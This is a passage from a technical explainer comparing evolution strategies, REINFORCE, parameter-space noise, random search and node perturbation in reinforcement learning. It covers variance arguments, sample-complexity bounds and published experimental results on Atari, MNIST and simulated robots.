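But some of the speed-up may come from larger parameter updates. The REINFORCE formula adds up one score per action, as if each action had its own noise. For a policy with one weight, like the one in this experiment, each score equals ε/σ under SDE, so the sum is T times the score of the single draw. Both agents had the same learning rate, so by these formulas the average SDE update was about T times as large as the other agent's. A fairer test would have tuned the learning rate for each agent.

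The same doubt applies to their most striking result. In episodes of 500 steps, a simulated robot arm had to catch and hold a falling ball. Out of 100 training runs, REINFORCE with fresh noise produced 7 policies that made good catches, and REINFORCE with SDE produced 68. Rückstieß and colleagues repeated the experiment with the episodic natural actor-critic, a policy-gradient method that rescales the gradient according to how much the scores vary. With one weight, this rescaling cancels the extra factor of T. The results for SDE and fresh noise were also closer with this method. SDE produced slightly fewer good catches but more catches overall, and it often lost a good policy because it kept exploring.

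### How variance grows with the length of an episode

Salimans and colleagues gave a general argument for why long episodes favour ES. They assume that the return depends only weakly on any single action, as in most hard problems. The variance of each estimator is then roughly the variance of the return times the variance of the score:

Var(REINFORCE estimate) ≈ Var(R) · Var(Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ; sₜ, θ))

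Var(ES estimate) ≈ Var(R) · Var(ε/σ)

If both methods explore about equally, Var(R) is similar in the two lines, so the difference in variance comes from the scores. REINFORCE's score is a sum of T terms. Each term has mean zero whatever happened earlier in the episode, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the terms have similar variances, the variance of the score grows in proportion to T. ES has a single score, ε/σ, for the whole episode, so the variance of its score doesn't depend on the number of actions.

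The comparison leaves out the number of weights, d. The ES score ε/σ has d entries, each with variance 1/σ², so its mean squared length is d/σ². For REINFORCE, consider a linear policy with one output, where the action noise at each step has the standard deviation σ‖x‖ that the weight noise would give it. Each action's score then has a mean squared length of 1/σ², and the score for an episode of T actions has T/σ². This measure therefore grows with the number of actions for REINFORCE and with the number of weights for ES. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 actions, it is 100,000 for REINFORCE. For ES it is 300 with three weights, 100,000 with a thousand and 100 million with a million. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell later derived formal bounds for this trade-off.

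The assumption of equal Var(R) also needs care, as a policy with one weight shows. Let the input always be 1, so that each action is θ plus noise. The return is the sum of the T actions plus an outside disturbance with variance v, such as gusts of wind. The true gradient is T, and with a baseline that removes the average return, the exact variances are

2T² + vT/σ² for REINFORCE and 2T² + v/σ² for ES.

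With T = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and v = 100, this gives a variance of 12 million for REINFORCE and about 2 million for ES. Without wind, the two variances are equal for any T. ES does better with wind because the wind multiplies only one score, rather than the thousand in REINFORCE. Having a single score gives ES no other advantage here, because it repeats its noise at every step, which makes the return itself vary far more. The repeated noise also means that each additional weight with no effect on the action adds about 1 million to the variance of ES, so ten of them are enough to cancel its advantage in this example.

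Salimans and colleagues argue that the number of weights matters less than it seems. Giving a linear model two copies of every input, each with its own weight, doubles the number of weights but doesn't make the problem harder. ES behaves exactly as before if you halve both the learning rate and the variance of the noise. (They write that the standard deviation should be halved, but the sum of two independent perturbations has the original variance when each has half of it.) They also report slightly better Atari results with a larger network than with a smaller one.

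The argument is sound for duplicated weights, because noise that cancels between two copies can never affect an action. It doesn't cover weights that matter only for inputs that don't occur in the episode. If a linear policy takes T actions in an episode, each a single number, those actions depend on at most T directions in the space of its weights. When the number of weights d is much larger than T, most of each ES update lies in directions that had no effect on the episode's actions.

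### Shortening the effective horizon

The variance argument applies to the plainest form of REINFORCE, which multiplies every score by the whole return. Policy-gradient methods rarely do this in practice. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and the reward at each step is independent noise of equal variance. Multiplying each of the 1,000 scores by the sum of all 1,000 rewards produces a million units of variance, where a unit is the variance of one reward times the variance of one score. Multiplying each score by only the rewards that come after its action roughly halves the variance, to 500,500 units, and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

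Discounting helps far more. It weights a reward k steps after the action by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99 the total falls to about 48,000. Discounting also introduces bias, since a reward 500 steps later counts for only 0.7% of its value. An early move that decides the game much later therefore gets little credit. Salimans and colleagues acknowledge that discounting was critical to the success of policy gradients on Atari games, where the effects of most actions are short-lived.

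Another remedy is a value function, a second learned function that estimates the expected later return from each state. Using it as a baseline introduces no bias, because the state is fixed before the agent draws its action. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) derives this and advises always using a baseline. Many methods also replace the later rewards with the estimate. This removes much more noise, but errors in the estimate then bias the gradient.

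ES can't use these remedies in the same way, because it draws its noise once, before any reward, and that draw influences every reward. There are no earlier rewards to leave out. Drawing noise only once makes ES attractive when actions have long-lasting effects and good value estimates are hard to learn, and Salimans and colleagues recommend it for that case. When rewards quickly follow the actions that cause them, ES ignores timing information that REINFORCE can use.

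### OpenAI's results in 2017

OpenAI announced its study in March 2017, when most researchers regarded ES as too inefficient for large neural networks. Much of the appeal of ES was its speed on many computers. If every worker has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct all the perturbations and has to send only the return of its episode. Policy-gradient workers have to exchange whole gradients. Salimans and colleagues needed about 11 hours to train a simulated humanoid to walk on one 18-core machine, and under 10 minutes with 1,440 workers on 80 machines.

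This measures elapsed time, and ES did less well on the amount of data it needed. On simulated control tasks, it was compared with TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy. To match TRPO's final performance, ES needed only 0.3 times as much data on a swimming task and 0.6 times as much on a running task, but 7 times as much on hopping and 8 times as much on two-legged walking.

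On Atari games, Salimans and colleagues compared ES with A3C, a policy-gradient method with a learned value function. They write that ES matched A3C's final performance on most games with 3 to 10 times as much data. ES partly offset this by using less computation for the same amount of data, since it needs neither backpropagation nor a value function. At roughly equal computation, ES scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28.

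The scores differ greatly between games, which the averages don't show. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, A3C scored 0.1 and ES scored 31. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, A3C scored 552 and ES scored 9.5. These scores are consistent with the difference in noise. Crossing a road takes persistent movement in one direction, which a single draw of the weights can produce, while Breakout requires constant, precise reactions to the screen. But two games chosen for their contrast can't establish the cause, because the algorithms also differ in many other ways.

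The action-frequency test addressed episode length more directly. Atari agents usually repeat each action for several frames to make fewer decisions. Salimans and colleagues trained ES on Pong with each action lasting one, two, three or four frames. An agent makes about four times as many decisions per game with one-frame actions as with four-frame actions, but ES learned about equally fast in all four settings, within around 100 updates. This supports the claim that the ES estimate doesn't get worse as T grows, though the test covered only one game and didn't include a REINFORCE run for comparison.

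"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" reports that some humanoids trained with ES learned to walk sideways or backwards, gaits never observed with TRPO. Such a gait requires a coordinated change over many steps. Noise that differs at every step is unlikely to produce one, whereas perturbing the weights changes every stride in a related way.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, rebuilt OpenAI's method with help from Salimans and roughly reproduced its scores on eight Atari games, using a network of 1.7 million weights. They then tested an evolution strategy from the 1970s that averages only the best candidates of each round. After training equivalent to 5 hours on 800 processors, it did significantly better than OpenAI's method in 9 of 24 paired runs and significantly worse in 7. The score-function estimate was therefore not essential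 to ES's performance on these games. The two methods share the noise in the weights and the selection by total return.

### Parameter noise with backpropagation

Where to add noise and how to turn rewards into updates are separate choices. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) adds noise to the parameters, as ES does, but uses a different update. Its agents perturb their weights at the start of each episode, act with the perturbed weights until the end, and learn by standard methods that use backpropagation and the timing of rewards.

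The policy-gradient version evaluates the usual REINFORCE score at the perturbed weights, and the policy still samples its actions. Its expected update is the same as that of ES, by the identity derived earlier, but its individual updates lack the random entries that ES adds for unused weights.

"Parameter Space Noise for Exploration" also tests parameter noise with DQN (Deep Q-Network), a method that learns the value of each action and normally explores by choosing a random action now and then. On 21 Atari games, parameter noise often did better than random actions, especially on games that require consistent behavior, such as Freeway and the driving game Enduro. DQN with parameter noise also beat OpenAI's published ES scores on 15 of the 21 games, after training on 40 million frames against ES's 1 billion. Consistent exploration therefore doesn't require the ES estimator, and on these games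 DQN needed far less data with an update that uses more information than ES's.

Parameter noise is harder to tune than action noise because the same σ can have a tiny effect on one network and a drastic effect on another. Plappert and colleagues measure how much the perturbed policy's actions differ from the original's, and raise or lower σ to keep this difference near a target. They base the target on the size of ordinary action noise, which also makes their comparison of the two kinds of noise fairer.

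### A policy that always takes the same action

REINFORCE can learn only if the policy sometimes varies its actions. Take a softmax policy with two actions, and let z = θ·x be the difference between their ratings. It takes action 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the expected REINFORCE gradient for z is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

At z = 9.2, p is 0.9999. The agent tries action 0 about once in 10,000 trials, and even if that action is much better, the expected gradient is only a ten-thousandth of the difference in return. At p = 1 the score is zero on every trial. Returns may still vary by chance, but the action never changes, so REINFORCE can't correlate returns with actions.

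Noise in the weights can still change the behaviour of such a policy. Suppose the agent always takes the higher-rated action, and ES perturbs its weights so that z shifts with a standard deviation of σ‖x‖. If σ‖x‖ is 5, the shift reverses a margin of 9.2 in about 3 episodes out of 100. In those episodes the agent takes the better action and earns a higher return, so ES moves the weights towards the perturbations that reversed the choice. If σ‖x‖ is 0.5, practically no perturbation reverses the choice, so ES gets no learning signal either.

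The contrast is greater when success requires many consistent choices. An agent that picks left or right by a coin toss at each step has about one chance in a million of going right 20 times in a row. But policies that always go right can be common among randomly perturbed ones. Plappert and colleagues tested such a task, a chain of states with a tiny reward near the start and a large one at the far end. DQN with random actions failed completely once the chain was moderately long, while DQN with parameter noise succeeded. Only parameter noise led to a successful policy in two control tasks, swinging up a pole and driving a car up a hill, where the agent got no reward until it had nearly succeeded.

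They caution that the chain suits their method unusually well, because the best policy is to go right in every state. If the best action differed from state to state, random weights would be less likely to produce it. Parameter noise failed too in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long and varied sequence of moves before the first reward.

ES has its own version of the problem. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly perturbed networks tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen. The action could differ between networks, but few networks responded to the game, so their returns gave little information about how to play it. The researchers fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of observations collected at the start of training. This made the untrained policies sensitive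 to small changes in the image, and their actions became varied enough to earn occasional rewards. With this change, ES could match policy gradients on most of the games. For hopping and swimming robots, the researchers increased variety by restricting each part of the action to ten possible values, so that a small change in the weights could produce a sudden change in movement.

ES can get stuck even when nearby policies behave differently, if none of them scores higher. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues ended with an agent that dived to the bottom and shot left and right until its oxygen ran out. Surfacing for air would have let it keep playing, but that takes a more complex policy, and the simple one already scored far above random play.

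## Digit recognition and control tasks: parameter count against episode length

The variance of ES grows with the number of weights, and the variance of REINFORCE grows with the number of actions in an episode. Which method learns faster should therefore depend on which number is larger. Vemula and colleagues derived formal bounds based on this expectation, then compared adding noise to the parameters with adding noise to the actions on the same problems.

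Policy gradients can be described as a combination of zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values, and first-order optimisation, which also uses its slope. REINFORCE is zeroth-order in the reward because it does not use the slope of the reward with respect to the actions, but it is first-order in the policy because it uses the policy Jacobian. ES uses neither derivative, so it is zeroth-order in both the reward and the policy.

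For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, the gradient of the expected return J splits in the same way:

∇J = Σₜ E[(policy Jacobian at step t) × (slope of the later return with respect to aₜ)].

A learner that perturbs actions computes the Jacobian exactly and uses trial and error only to estimate the slope, which has one entry for each number in the action. ES uses trial and error to estimate the product of the two, which has d entries.

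### The bounds

The bounds below give the number of samples needed, up to constant factors. In this section, ε is the learner's error tolerance, not the noise vector from the earlier formulas.

| Problem | Noise in the parameters | Noise in the actions |
|---|---|---|
| One action, linear policy with b inputs | b²/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ |
| T actions of p numbers each, policy with d weights | d²/ε³ | p²T⁴/ε⁴ |

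The one-step problem is linear regression with restricted feedback. In each round the learner receives b inputs, predicts a number, and finds out the squared error of its prediction but not the correct answer. The bounds are on the number of rounds needed to bring its average loss within ε of the loss of the best fixed weights. They hold even if an adversary chooses the inputs and answers. When b is 1,000, the bound for parameter noise is a million times the bound for action noise.

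For longer episodes, the bounds are on the number of updates needed to bring the average squared length of the gradient down to ε or less. At that point the return is nearly flat around the current weights, but the policy may still be poor. Each update takes two episodes if the noise is added to the parameters, or one if it is added to the actions.

To see where d comes from, consider how the parameter-noise learner estimates the gradient. It picks a random direction u of length 1 in the space of weights, runs one episode with the weights θ + δu and one with θ − δu, and computes

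d · (R₊ − R₋)/(2δ) · u.

The factor d is needed because a random direction recovers, on average, only 1/d of the gradient. But this factor also magnifies any chance difference between the two returns, so randomness in the environment adds variance proportional to d².

The action-noise learner, which Vemula and colleagues call ExAct, picks one of the T steps at random, perturbs the action at that step, and follows the policy without noise at every other step. The gradient is a sum over T steps and the learner samples only one, so it multiplies its estimate by T. It also multiplies by p, for the same reason that the other learner multiplies by d. The variance is therefore proportional to p²T² and doesn't depend on d, as long as the size of the Jacobian doesn't grow with d. Larger perturbations reduce this variance but add a bias that grows with T, and the best compromise gives p²T⁴.

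### Where the methods draw level

The two multi-step bounds are equal when d = pT²/√ε. For an episode of 10 actions, with one number per action and ε = 0.01, this gives 1,000 weights. Parameter noise has the smaller bound when the policy has fewer weights than this, and action noise does when it has more. At 1,000 weights, both worst-case bounds are a trillion updates, far more than real training takes.

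The crossover also depends on details of the proof. The bound for action noise has an extra factor of 1/ε because the proof adds the bias directly to the final error. If the proof instead uses the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b², the bias enters as its square, the bound becomes p²T⁴/ε³, and the crossover moves to d = pT².

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2020), in *Exploration in Action Space*, give a simpler rule. They perturb all T actions at once and compare the sizes of the two gradient estimates, which leads them to prefer parameter noise when d is less than pT. For one number per action, the three rules put the crossover at very different numbers of weights:

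| Rule | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Published bounds, with ε = 0.01 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Bounds with the squared bias | 100 | 10,000 |
| Size of the gradient estimates | 10 | 100 |

Under all three rules, more weights favour action noise and longer episodes favour parameter noise, but none reliably predicts when one method becomes better than the other. The bounds are upper bounds, so a method may do much better than its bound, and comparing two bounds can't prove that one method is worse. The bounds also assume that the return is a smooth function of the weights and that an episode's total cost stays below a fixed limit regardless of its length.

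ExAct is also a weaker method than REINFORCE, because it learns from one perturbed action per episode while REINFORCE perturbs every action. ExAct's factor of T contributes a factor of T² to the variance, whereas the mean squared length of REINFORCE's score grows only in proportion to T. Some dependence on the horizon still seems unavoidable. Vemula and colleagues cite a lower bound by Tu and Recht (2018) that establishes it for action noise in a standard control problem. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) compares PGPE with a version of REINFORCE that credits each action only with later rewards. Its bound for action noise has one more factor of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), than its bound for parameter noise.

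### Digits and regression: one action, many weights

In their experiments, Vemula and colleagues used Augmented Random Search (ARS) for parameter noise. ARS is a variant of ES that Mania, Guy and Recht introduced in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018).

The first test was MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The network had 21,840 weights and chose among ten digits. Instead of the correct label for each image, it received a reward of +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, so each image was an episode with one action. Over 10 training runs, REINFORCE clearly outperformed ARS for the same number of samples. However, REINFORCE also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, so the methods differed in more than where they added noise.

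The second test was linear regression with 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs, where the reward was minus the squared error. REINFORCE added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to its prediction. Increasing the number of inputs impaired learning with ARS but not with REINFORCE. When Vemula and colleagues tuned ARS for each problem, it worked best with 10 perturbation directions per update for 10 and 100 inputs, but with 200 for 1,000 inputs. REINFORCE learned faster than ARS but more slowly than ordinary supervised learning, which has access to the correct answer. This is consistent with REINFORCE being between a fully first-order and a fully zeroth-order method.

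### Control tasks: few weights, more actions

To test the effect of horizon, Vemula and colleagues trained two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, whose episodes can run for any length without ending early. They compared ARS with ExAct at every horizon from 1 to 15 actions, with 10,000 training episodes each time. ExAct got higher rewards at the shortest horizons, but ARS overtook it as the episodes became longer and still had a large lead in tests with up to 200 actions.

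Vemula and colleagues give the number of weights in their linear policies as 8 for Swimmer and 17 for HalfCheetah, but these are the numbers of inputs. A full linear policy needs a weight for every pair of input and output, or 16 for Swimmer's two motor commands and 102 for HalfCheetah's six. With the full counts, the crossovers are at 8 and 17 actions under the rule d = pT, and at about 3 and 4 under d = pT². All four are far below the 1,000 actions in a typical episode of the standard benchmarks.

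A third control task used REINFORCE itself. Vemula and colleagues generated random systems with a state of 100 numbers, in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and a single control number. The policy therefore had 100 weights. They counted the samples each method needed to come within 5% of optimal performance, for horizons between 10 and 160.

REINFORCE consistently needed fewer samples than ARS up to a horizon of 40. The simplest rule, d = pT, predicts a crossover at 100, but ARS needed fewer samples only at 160, where REINFORCE's results varied greatly between runs. The bounds were further off and would have put the crossover at 10 actions or fewer.

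Randomness in the environment also affects parameter noise. Without this randomness, the bound for parameter noise improves from d²/ε³ to d²/ε². When Vemula and colleagues increased the random disturbances in a similar control problem, ARS needed more samples to reach a nearly flat point.

### Random search on simulated robots

These experiments were partly an attempt to explain a surprising result from the year before. Mania and colleagues had trained simulated robots to walk using linear policies instead of neural networks, and their simple random search often needed less data than deep reinforcement learning.

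Like OpenAI's ES, ARS evaluates perturbations in mirrored pairs. It moves the weights along each direction in proportion to the difference in return between the two episodes, with three changes to this basic method:

- It divides each step by the standard deviation of the returns. On the humanoid robot this spread grew so much during training that, without the division, steps at update 300 would have been about a thousand times larger than at the start.
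- It rescales the inputs to have similar ranges. Otherwise the same change to a weight would have a much larger effect on the action for an input near 100 than for one near 1.
- In some versions it keeps only the directions that produced the highest returns.

Mania and colleagues compared how much data ARS needed with published figures for TRPO and OpenAI's ES. The table gives the number of simulator steps, in millions, needed to reach a fixed score.

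| Task | ARS | OpenAI's ES | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 0.06 | 1.39 | 4.59 |
| Hopping | 2.00 | 31.6 | 4.56 |
| Two-legged walking | 8.14 | 37.9 | 4.81 |

ARS also trained the humanoid with up to 15 times less processor time than ES. But on HalfCheetah, Soft Actor-Critic, a newer deep method, scored about 11,500 after 10 million steps, compared with about 5,000 for ARS.

The crossover rules explain much of this success. The two-legged walker has 17 inputs and 6 motor commands, so a linear policy has 102 weights. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 6,000 motor commands, and action noise perturbs each of them.

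Some features of the comparison favoured ARS, however. The hopping and walking benchmarks pay a bonus for every step on which the robot doesn't fall. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points from the bonus, and ARS tended to produce policies that stood still. Mania and colleagues therefore removed the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. They suspect that the benchmark's designers included it to help policies with random actions, which move constantly anyway.

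The ARS results in the table also come from only three runs per task, with settings tuned on those same runs. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training 100 times, about 70% of runs succeeded on most tasks, but only 20% did on two-legged walking. They point out that tuning can make any method look more efficient, since published sample counts usually leave out the episodes used for tuning.

Comparing ARS with OpenAI's ES hints that the number of weights is a poor predictor of how much data is needed. On two-legged walking, OpenAI's network had two hidden layers of 64 units and about 5,700 weights, 56 times as many as ARS's linear policy, but ES needed only about five times as much data. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the number of weights.

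### How closely ES follows the true gradient

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the accuracy of ES updates directly. They trained a network with 3,274,634 weights on MNIST, this time with access to the correct labels. For each batch of 50 images, they compared the gradient that ES estimated from the losses of randomly perturbed networks with the true gradient computed by backpropagation.

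With 10,000 perturbations per update, the ES estimate had an average correlation of only 3.9% with the true gradient. After 2,000 updates, the network trained by ES still classified 96.99% of test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for a network trained with the true gradient. The true gradient is itself noisy because it depends on the batch, and the gradients of two different batches had a correlation of just 39%.

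Raising the correlation to 20% took about 274,000 perturbations. The (d + 1)-fold squared error of a single random direction, given earlier, explains both numbers. Averaging n independent directions divides this error by n, so the correlation with the true gradient is about

√(n/(n + d)).

OpenAI's method uses mirrored pairs, so 10,000 perturbed networks would provide 5,000 independent directions. The formula then gives 3.9%, and for 274,000 networks it gives 20.0%. **So the raw number of weights does determine how closely an ES update matches the gradient.**

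Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with the true gradient plus random noise, choosing the amount of noise to give the same 3.9% correlation. Its learning curve was almost identical to that of ES, down to small fluctuations, so ES behaved like gradient descent with added noise. They used this substitute, which took less computation than ES, to predict the results of longer training. After 40,000 updates, accuracy was 98.39% at 4% correlation and 98.99% at 20%, compared with 99.11% for the true gradient.

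These results are consistent with ARS's poor performance on the other MNIST test. A perturbed network's loss depends on the probability it assigns to the correct digit, which can change even when the predicted digit doesn't. A reward of +1 or −1 carries much less information than this loss. Zhang and colleagues also used thousands of network evaluations per update, whereas backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass. They don't recommend ES when the gradient is available.

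### Duplicated inputs and effective dimension

At 3.9% correlation, more than 99.8% of the squared length of an ES update is noise. The network could still learn because most of this noise had little effect on its answers.

The duplicated inputs of Salimans and colleagues, described earlier, are an extreme case. The extra weights lower the correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient but need not slow ES down. Salimans and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of optimization depends on the problem's "intrinsic dimension", which can be much smaller than d.

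One way to make this precise is to ask how much an update loses through its own noise. Let g be the gradient, α the learning rate and n the number of independent directions per update. The expected gain from the slope is α‖g‖², the same as for the exact gradient. The noise then reduces the return wherever the return curves downwards. Near a maximum, let λ₁, …, λ_d be the curvatures in d perpendicular directions. The noise has a variance of about ‖g‖²/n in each, so its expected cost is

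α²‖g‖² (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/(2n).

A step along the exact gradient also overshoots, at a cost of at most α²‖g‖²λ_max/2, where λ_max is the largest curvature. The two costs are equal when n reaches

**effective dimension = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/λ_max.**

With about this many directions per update, ES can use nearly the same learning rate as exact gradient ascent. With fewer, it needs a smaller learning rate and more updates. The effective dimension is d if the objective curves equally in all directions and 1 if it curves in only one.

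Duplicating every input doubles each original curvature and adds d directions with zero curvature. The sum and maximum of the curvatures both double, so the effective dimension stays the same.

The formula also fits the earlier results for linear policies. With a single repeated input, the return curves in only one direction, but Werfel and colleagues used new random inputs, which made it curve in every direction.

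An effective dimension far below 3.3 million would explain why ES could train the large MNIST network with only 5,000 directions per update, and would help explain how ES could later succeed on language models with billions of weights. But the effective dimension can't be inferred from the number of weights, and a smaller network isn't necessarily easier to train. When Zhang and colleagues used ES to train an MNIST network with only 28,938 weights, accuracy stalled at about 98.7% with 10,000 perturbations per update. Reaching 99% took 50,000 perturbations per update, more than the number of weights in the network.

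## Noise on the hidden units: what backpropagation adds

ES searches over every weight, so its estimates get noisier as the network grows. REINFORCE avoids most of this search because backpropagation computes how each weight affects the policy's output. A third option is to add noise to the hidden units, the nodes between the network's input and its output. This option shows how much of REINFORCE's advantage comes from using the network's internal structure.

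### The two factors of a REINFORCE update

Take a policy whose network computes outputs y₁, …, y_K, such as a rating for each action. By the chain rule, the score of a sampled action a with respect to one weight θⱼ is

∂log π(a)/∂θⱼ = Σₖ (∂log π(a)/∂yₖ) × (∂yₖ/∂θⱼ).

The term ∂log π(a)/∂yₖ is the score at the output, which depends on the action the agent sampled. The term ∂yₖ/∂θⱼ is an entry of the policy Jacobian, which carries the output score back to each weight. The learner multiplies the result by α(R − b) to get the update.

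The reward affects the update only through R − b, a single number that all the weights share. Once the agent has acted, the learner could compute the scores of all the weights and store them as a vector. The return would then determine only how far to move along this vector, and whether to go forwards or backwards. The same is true of ES, where the stored vector is ε/σ. Methods that use the timing of rewards replace R − b with a different number for each action, but all the weights still share that number.

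The credit a weight receives therefore depends on how it affects the probability of the sampled action. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and its single output y is the log-odds of action 1, whose probability is currently 0.9. The score at the output is 0.1 if the agent takes action 1 and −0.9 if it takes action 0. Suppose the agent takes action 0 and earns a high return. A hidden unit that strongly raised y then gets a large update that reduces its effect on y, which makes action 0 more likely. Its weights may change more than any others, even though the unit had made action 0 less likely.

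The reward may also be due to luck, as when the Pong policy won a point despite a foolish move. A large change to a weight after one episode is therefore not evidence that the computation that weight took part in caused the reward.

### A network with an inactive unit

A network with two hidden units shows what the Jacobian contributes. The input is 1. Each unit multiplies it by an incoming weight to get its summed input, then outputs that value if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The action is the sum of the two units' outputs, each multiplied by an outgoing weight.

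| | Incoming weight | Summed input | Output | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The action is 0.5, so the return from the three-weight example, R = −(a − 1)², is −0.25. This value is again the baseline.

Suppose REINFORCE adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and samples an action of 1. The advantage is 0.25 and the output score is 0.5/0.5² = 2, so their product is 0.5. REINFORCE then multiplies this product by the Jacobian, whose entries are 0.5 for unit 1's incoming weight, 1 for its outgoing weight, and 0 for both weights of unit 2.

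ES perturbs all four weights. Suppose σ = 0.1 and the draw is ε = (1, 1, 0.5, −2), in the order of the table below. Then unit 2 stays off, the action is 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66, and the advantage is about 0.134.

| | Unit 1, incoming | Unit 1, outgoing | Unit 2, incoming | Unit 2, outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE estimate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ES estimate | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.67 | −2.69 |

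Both zeros for unit 2 are exact, because a small change to its incoming weight leaves the unit off and its outgoing weight multiplies an output of 0. ES instead gives these weights random changes with a mean of practically zero and a standard deviation of about 1.1. In the three-weight example, the input of 0 was enough to identify the useless weight. Here unit 2 receives the same input as unit 1, so identifying its useless weights also requires knowing that the unit is off.

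If unit 2's incoming weight is changed from −1 to −0.05, the unit is close to its threshold but still off. The Jacobian still has zeros for both of its weights, so REINFORCE will never change them, however many episodes it runs with this input. But ES switches the unit on whenever ε for the incoming weight is above 0.5, which happens in 31% of draws. Since the outgoing weight is 2, switching the unit on raises the action towards the best value of 1. The ES estimate for the incoming weight averages about 0.46 over all draws, almost as large as the true gradient for unit 1's incoming weight.

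ES can find this benefit because its perturbations are large enough to push the unit across the threshold. With σ = 0.01, the unit would switch on in only about 3 in 10 million draws. Crossing the threshold can also hurt. If the outgoing weight were −2, switching on would lower the action, and ES would on average push the incoming weight further down.

Noise in the actions can't reveal any of this, because it is added after the hidden units. If both units were off, REINFORCE could sample actions near 1 and get high returns, but the Jacobian would be all zeros and no weight would change. This problem matters less in a large network trained on many inputs, since a unit that is off for one input is usually on for another.

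### Node perturbation

Node perturbation adds noise to each unit's summed input and correlates that noise with the reward. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* describes the method in four steps:

1. During the episode, add random noise ξᵢ(t) to unit i at each time t.
2. At each connection, add up the products of this noise and the input xⱼ(t) arriving there. The sum is the connection's eligibility trace.
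3. At the end of the episode, observe the return.
4. Change each weight in proportion to its eligibility trace times R − b.

If the noise has standard deviation s, the update is

Δwᵢⱼ = α (R − b) Σₜ ξᵢ(t) xⱼ(t)/s².

This is the score-function estimator again, with each unit's noisy summed input as the action. The score of that action is ξᵢ/s², and the derivative of the summed input with respect to a weight is the input xⱼ. The update to each connection therefore depends only on its own input, the noise at its own unit, and the shared reward. Neuroscientists use the rule as a model of learning in the brain partly because it doesn't require a separate system for sending derivatives backwards.

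With node perturbation, the inactive unit's outgoing weight gets an update of exactly zero, as with backpropagation, because the weight's input is the unit's output, which is 0. The incoming weight gets random changes, as with ES, because the rule doesn't use the unit's slope. If the unit is close to its threshold, the noise can switch it on, so node perturbation can also detect the benefit that the derivative misses.

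The rule uses the fact that a unit sums its inputs, so it avoids the weight noise that cancels within the sum. Backpropagation also uses the slope of every unit and the strength of every connection between that unit and the output.

### The cost of each missing derivative

The study by Werfel and colleagues described earlier quantifies the value of these pieces of knowledge. It compared output noise, weight perturbation (the one-sample form of ES), and the exact gradient, which uses the correct answer for each example. Their linear network has no hidden units, so node perturbation is the same as REINFORCE. The table gives the results for n inputs and m outputs, with each method at the learning rate that reduces its error fastest.

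| Method | Approximate share of the error removed per example | With 20 inputs and 25 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1/n | 1/20 |
| Noise on the outputs | 1/(mn) | 1/500 |
| Noise on the weights | 1/(mn²) | 1/10,000 |

In a network of this size, estimating the gradient from output noise, rather than computing it exactly, makes learning 25 times slower, because the learner has to find out by trial and error which outputs should rise and which should fall. Adding the noise to the weights instead makes it another 20 times slower, the factor of n mentioned earlier.

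Werfel and colleagues also found that the three methods learn equally fast at the same, very small learning rate, because their average updates are the same and the noise does noticeable harm only when the steps are large. They confirmed this in a two-layer network of nonlinear units with 10 units per layer. At a learning rate of 0.0004, all three learning curves matched. At 0.004, weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at 0.04, node perturbation failed too.

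### Tasks that extend over time

That comparison gave the network a separate reward after each example. When a single reward follows many time steps, weight noise does comparatively well because it stays fixed for the whole trial, as with the simulated robots. Node perturbation has to draw new noise at every step, since constant noise could improve only the time-average of a unit's summed input.

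In the linear networks that Züge and colleagues trained on one fixed sequence, weight perturbation and node perturbation learned at the same speed but levelled off at different errors. The final error was proportional to the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary for weight perturbation, and to the number of time steps for node perturbation. For inputs that vary in 50 directions over 100 steps, weight perturbation ended with about half the error of node perturbation.

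The difference arises because changing the weights can only change the output in ways the network can learn. Node noise also causes output changes that no setting of the weights could reproduce, and these affect the reward but carry no useful information. If the inputs change slowly, noise that also changes slowly reduces these uninformative changes.

Their drawing task favoured weight noise. A fixed network of 500 units produced signals for 500 time steps, and the learner adjusted only the output weights to trace a butterfly. The signals varied mainly in about five directions. Weight perturbation learned faster at first and ended with a lower error, though the two methods performed similarly when the noise was tiny. In a memory task, a network of 200 units had to report whether two pulses had come from different sources. Both methods reached perfect accuracy within 2,000 trials in the typical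 run.

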